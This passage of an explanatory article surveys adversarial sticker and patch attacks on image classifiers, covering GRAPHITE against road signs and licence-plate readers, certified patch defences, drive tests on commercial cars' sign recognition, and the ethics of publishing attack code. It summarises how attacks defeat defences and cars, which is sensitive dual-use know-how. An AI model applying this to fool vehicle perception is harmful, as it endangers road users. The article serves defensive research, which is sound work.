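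The attacks on licence plates took an average of 12,950 queries, a tenth of the number for a road sign, but they ran more slowly. In the notes to their code, Feng and colleagues say a typical attack takes about two hours, most of which the program spends saving each image to a file and reading it back for OpenALPR.

The team mounted the frames on two expired plates and took 40 photographs of each. OpenALPR misread the Washington plate in 82.5% of the photographs with the frame and in none without it. It misread the Michigan plate in 67.5% with the frame and 17.5% without it. The simulated rates were 80% for Washington and 86% for Michigan, so the simulation again ranked the two attacks in the wrong order.

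The errors on the Michigan plate were also smaller. Correcting a wrong reading took an average of about 1.7 character insertions, deletions or replacements, compared with about 3.8 for the Washington plate, so a search that tolerates a couple of wrong characters might still find the Michigan car. In an earlier test by Feng and colleagues on a single plate, OpenALPR failed to find the plate in 40% of photographs and misread it in another 55%.

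All these photographs show a parked car from at most 20 feet away and at most 15 degrees to the side. YOLOv3 detected the car and supplied the crop, which OpenALPR then searched for the plate.

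## Defences, cars on the road and the case Prakash makes for such attacks

The road-sign classifier in these tests had no defence against stickers. To see whether a defence would help, Feng and colleagues attacked a classifier that used PatchGuard, then one of the strongest defences against adversarial patches. In a patch attack, the attacker may change any pixel inside one small area but none outside it.

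### PatchGuard and its single patch

An image classifier computes many intermediate numbers, called features, and combines them into a score for each class. In most modern classifiers, each feature depends on a large part of the picture, so one sticker can disturb nearly all of them. *PatchGuard* (2020) uses networks with small receptive fields, meaning each feature depends on only a small window of the picture. A sticker affects only the few features whose windows overlap it.

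Those few features can change the label only if they give unusually strong evidence for the wrong class. PatchGuard looks for a region with such strong evidence and leaves it out when adding up the scores. The attacker must therefore choose between a strong patch that PatchGuard removes and a weak one that has little effect.

GRAPHITE can avoid that choice by spreading its changes around the picture, so that many features each shift slightly towards the target. On 100 random pairs of CIFAR-10 images, its attacks averaged 68% transform-robustness and 155,800 queries, with masks averaging 194 of the 1,024 pixels. For the 33 pairs whose masks covered less than 10% of the image, transform-robustness was 77%. In one case, changing 10 pixels made the classifier label a dog as a cat.

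The simulated views were mild, with turns of at most 10 degrees to either side, no changes in lighting and little blur. Feng and colleagues chose them so that the unaltered pictures would keep their correct labels in more than half of the views on average. GRAPHITE had done better against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, reaching 87% with masks of about 126 pixels, even though most of the view changes in that test were harsher. PatchGuard may therefore have made the attack harder, but the comparison is rough because the two classifiers had different designs.

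These attacks don't contradict PatchGuard's mathematical guarantee, which covers only a single contiguous patch of limited size, and only on images that pass a check. For a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, or 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, the guarantee covers 47.3% of test images. GRAPHITE's average mask had nearly eight times that area and could be in several pieces. The guarantee therefore excludes a kind of attack that someone could carry out with a few stickers.

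### Guarantees against several patches

Two of PatchGuard's creators, Chong Xiang and Prateek Mittal, helped design a successor, *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), which works with any classifier. *PatchCleanser* hides parts of the picture behind blank squares. It normally uses 36 squares, placed so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is.

PatchCleanser classifies the picture once with each square in place. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each square that produced a minority label and classifies the picture again with that square and each of the others in turn. It returns the minority label only if all these results match it. If no minority label passes, it returns the majority label.

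The guarantee applies when the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every possible pair of squares. If one square hides the patch, the classifier then gives the correct label wherever the second square is placed. A wrong label can't pass the second round, because one of the added squares will hide the patch and restore the correct label. The best version of PatchCleanser certified 89.1% of CIFAR-10 images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image, meaning that no patch of that size could change their labels.

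Against K patches, the defence has to hide all of them at once, so it tries every combination of K squares. The guarantee requires correct labels under every combination of 2K squares. Xiang and colleagues tested this on 500 images from each dataset. They certified 91.2% of the CIFAR-10 images against one patch of 2%, and 76.6% against two patches of 1% each. On ImageNet, the share fell from 63.2% to 45.8%.

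The defender also has to choose K in advance. With 36 squares, certifying one picture takes 666 combinations for one patch, about 67,000 for two and about 2.4 million for three.

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, use a single round of squares to save time, overlapping them so that exactly k squares hide any given patch. If the labels disagree, the defence returns a label that appears exactly k times. Lyu and colleagues report certifying 96.4% of CIFAR-10 images against a 2.4% patch, but assume one rectangular patch of known size.

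Their guarantee also seems incomplete, because the theorems prove that the squares cover the patch but not that the voting rule picks the right label. Where the patch is still visible, it could make a wrong label appear exactly k times too, and the rule gives no way to tell the two labels apart.

Traffic signs are harder to protect than photographs of animals and vehicles because the difference between two signs may be a single small symbol. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tried PatchCleanser on 2,000 GTSRB images with two normally trained classifiers. It certified only 1.7% of the images with one classifier and 4.8% with the other. A blank square over the centre can hide the digits on a speed limit sign, making 30, 50 and 80 look the same.

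Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on signs partly covered by pairs of squares. This raised the certified share to 53.5% and 60.0%. However, the guarantee still applies to one patch covering 2.4% of the image, or 25 pixels on a 32 by 32 grid. GRAPHITE's stickers for a Stop sign averaged 116 pixels on a grid of the same size.

A defender can instead seek a guarantee against changes to pixels anywhere in the image. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, divide the pixels among many small classifiers, which vote on the label. Each pixel belongs to only one classifier, so changing it can switch at most one vote. If the winning label leads by 27 votes, switching 13 votes from it to the runner-up still leaves it one vote ahead.

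On CIFAR-10, the median guarantee was 13 pixels. For at least half of the images, that would cover a change as small as the 10-pixel attack on the dog, but it is far below GRAPHITE's average of 194 pixels. General guarantees are small partly because they cover so many possible attacks. A 5-by-5-pixel patch fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 784 positions, while there are roughly 10⁵⁰ ways to choose 25 separate pixels. According to *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), defences for scattered pixels also give poor guarantees against patches because they don't use the patch's shape.

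### Other countermeasures

Feng and colleagues suggest that PatchGuard could ignore several suspicious regions instead of one. But the defender wouldn't know how many pieces the attack had, and ignoring more regions could cause more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

They also suggest adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. They didn't test this, and it would be slow with the full label-only attack. At ten minutes per attack, attacking all 26,640 GTSRB training images that Saxena and colleagues used would take about six months on a single graphics card. The white-box version needs fewer runs of the classifier, and Feng and colleagues expect that tuning could make the method faster.

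A classifier's operator could also watch for suspicious sequences of queries, but Feng and colleagues expect the random changes of view to make GRAPHITE's queries harder to recognise.

Another approach is to change the signs. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, searched for symbols and colours that a classifier could still recognise under attack. They chose each symbol from a small set of alternatives, then adjusted its colour while training the classifier on attacked images.

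They tested the new signs against two kinds of attack, both by an attacker with full access to the classifier. One made faint changes to the whole picture, and the other added stickers covering about 5% of it. The baseline classifiers also had adversarial training, but on the standard signs.

| Attack | Attacked standard signs classified correctly | Attacked redesigned signs classified correctly |
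|---|---|---|
| Faint changes | 49.25% | 74.43% |
| Stickers | 67.53% | 83.86% |

Shua and colleagues also asked people to identify the signs. Among 108 participants, average accuracy was 94% for the standard signs, 93% for the signs designed to resist stickers and 90% for those designed to resist faint changes. But participants saw a key to the signs beforehand, so the study doesn't show whether drivers would understand the new signs without being taught.

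The sticker attack used four separate squares, so this test covered several patches, which most of the certified defences do not. But the stickers were much smaller than GRAPHITE's average mask and existed only in digital images. The experiment used synthetic pictures of seven signs, none of them a Stop or speed limit sign. A real redesign would also require road authorities to replace signs and drivers to learn them.

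### Do these attacks work on cars in use?

GRAPHITE's field test used a real sign but not a car's own recognition system. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reports that specially made signs consistently fooled one such commercial system in real driving conditions.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the computer security conference NDSS 2025. Two of the cars recognised Stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, which gave five functions to attack. The team tried to hide the signs from the cars with RP2 and two later methods, SIB and FTE. They designed each attack on two publicly available detectors, then tested the printed stickers against the cars without adjusting them to the cars' software.

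This made 30 combinations. For each, the team drove towards the sign three times at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Two combinations hid the sign on all three drives and the other 28 failed on all three, a success rate of 6.67%.

| Attack | Success on other models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
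| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successful attacks were on the same car's Stop sign function. Stickers can therefore defeat a commercial system, but no attack worked on that car's speed limit function or on the other cars.

Wang and colleagues think one reason may be that the cars store signs they have read. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. A hiding attack on such a car has to keep working until the car passes the sign, because a single correct reading is enough for the car to store it.

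If a car has ten independent chances to read a sign and an attack hides the sign 90% of the time, the chance of hiding it all ten times is only 35%. By contrast, a fake sign that fools the car 10% of the time has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten tries. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some earlier attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% down to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

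Memory can't explain every failed attack on the cars, though. The stickers fooled only one car, which did remember signs, and all six attacks failed on the only car that didn't remember them. The stickers may have transferred poorly from the detectors the team designed them on.

GRAPHITE wasn't among the attacks tested, and it would be difficult to run on these cars. A typical GRAPHITE attack takes 126,000 queries, and each could require a separate drive because the cars displayed a speed limit only after passing the sign. Even if the label is available to every user, as Feng and colleagues argue, an attacker would need a faster way to send pictures to the car's software.

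GRAPHITE is also meant to replace one label with another, so a car's memory of signs could both help and hinder it. The car could remember the Stop sign after a single correct reading, or add a false speed limit after a single wrong one. GRAPHITE's success rates in drive-by tests, 82% and 98% of frames, don't show which would happen in a car that remembers signs.

Newer attacks are designed to be less noticeable. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) put patches around the edge of a sign, leaving the main symbol clear, and match the patches' colour and texture to the background. They report success rates of up to 90% and tests with printed signs at various angles and distances. One of PatchCleanser's small squares couldn't cover a pattern that runs around the rim. Ji and colleagues compared their method with three earlier ones, and their review of earlier sign attacks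 describes RP2 but doesn't name GRAPHITE.

In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) use fluorescent ink that is transparent until the attacker shines an ultraviolet lamp on it. They report a success rate of 98.31% in low light and at least 96.72% against five common defences. Their attack can target a particular car, while a conventional sticker affects every car that passes.

### Why publish an attack?

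In *Robust physical perturbation attacks and defenses for deep learning visual classifiers*, a 2022 workshop talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Prakash suggested that the attacks GRAPHITE generates could help researchers develop and evaluate defences. He gave the test against PatchGuard as an example.

Feng and colleagues make a similar case in the ethics section of the GRAPHITE paper. They acknowledge that people could misuse the method to find weaknesses in real systems, but argue that designers need to find those weaknesses before deployment, and should perhaps start with label-only attacks because these need the least access.

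The obvious objection is that attackers can also use the code the team published. The label-only version may help them more than it helps designers, who have full access to their own models and can use the faster white-box version. The ethics section doesn't address this difference.

Some defenders, however, need attacks that work without access to a model's internals. Independent testers often lack that access for commercial products, as Wang and colleagues found with the cars. A label-only attack can also test a complete system, including steps that have no useful gradient.

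There is good evidence that withholding code makes defensive research harder. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three of their attacks because none had public code. Their version of SIB succeeded 84.5% of the time in a setting where the original paper reported 60.5%, so they couldn't be sure they were testing the same attack. Shua and colleagues lacked the code that RP2 used to place its stickers. They tried fixed positions, which worked poorly, and then built a stronger attack of their own.

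It's less clear how much GRAPHITE itself has helped. Its code was public by the time Shua and colleagues and Saxena and colleagues tested their defences, but both teams used other attacks. The PatchGuard test did expose a limit in that defence, but adversarial training with GRAPHITE was still a plan when the paper appeared. The immediate risk from the code also seems limited because an attack on a car would need so many queries, though nobody in these studies tried such an attack.

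The earlier stop-sign work seems to have had more influence on defence research. According to Prakash's University of Michigan faculty profile, it inspired GARD, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, on defending machine learning against deception. DARPA also helped fund GRAPHITE. Prakash later co-wrote a 2024 paper showing that attackers could manipulate language models even when a second model served as a safety guard.
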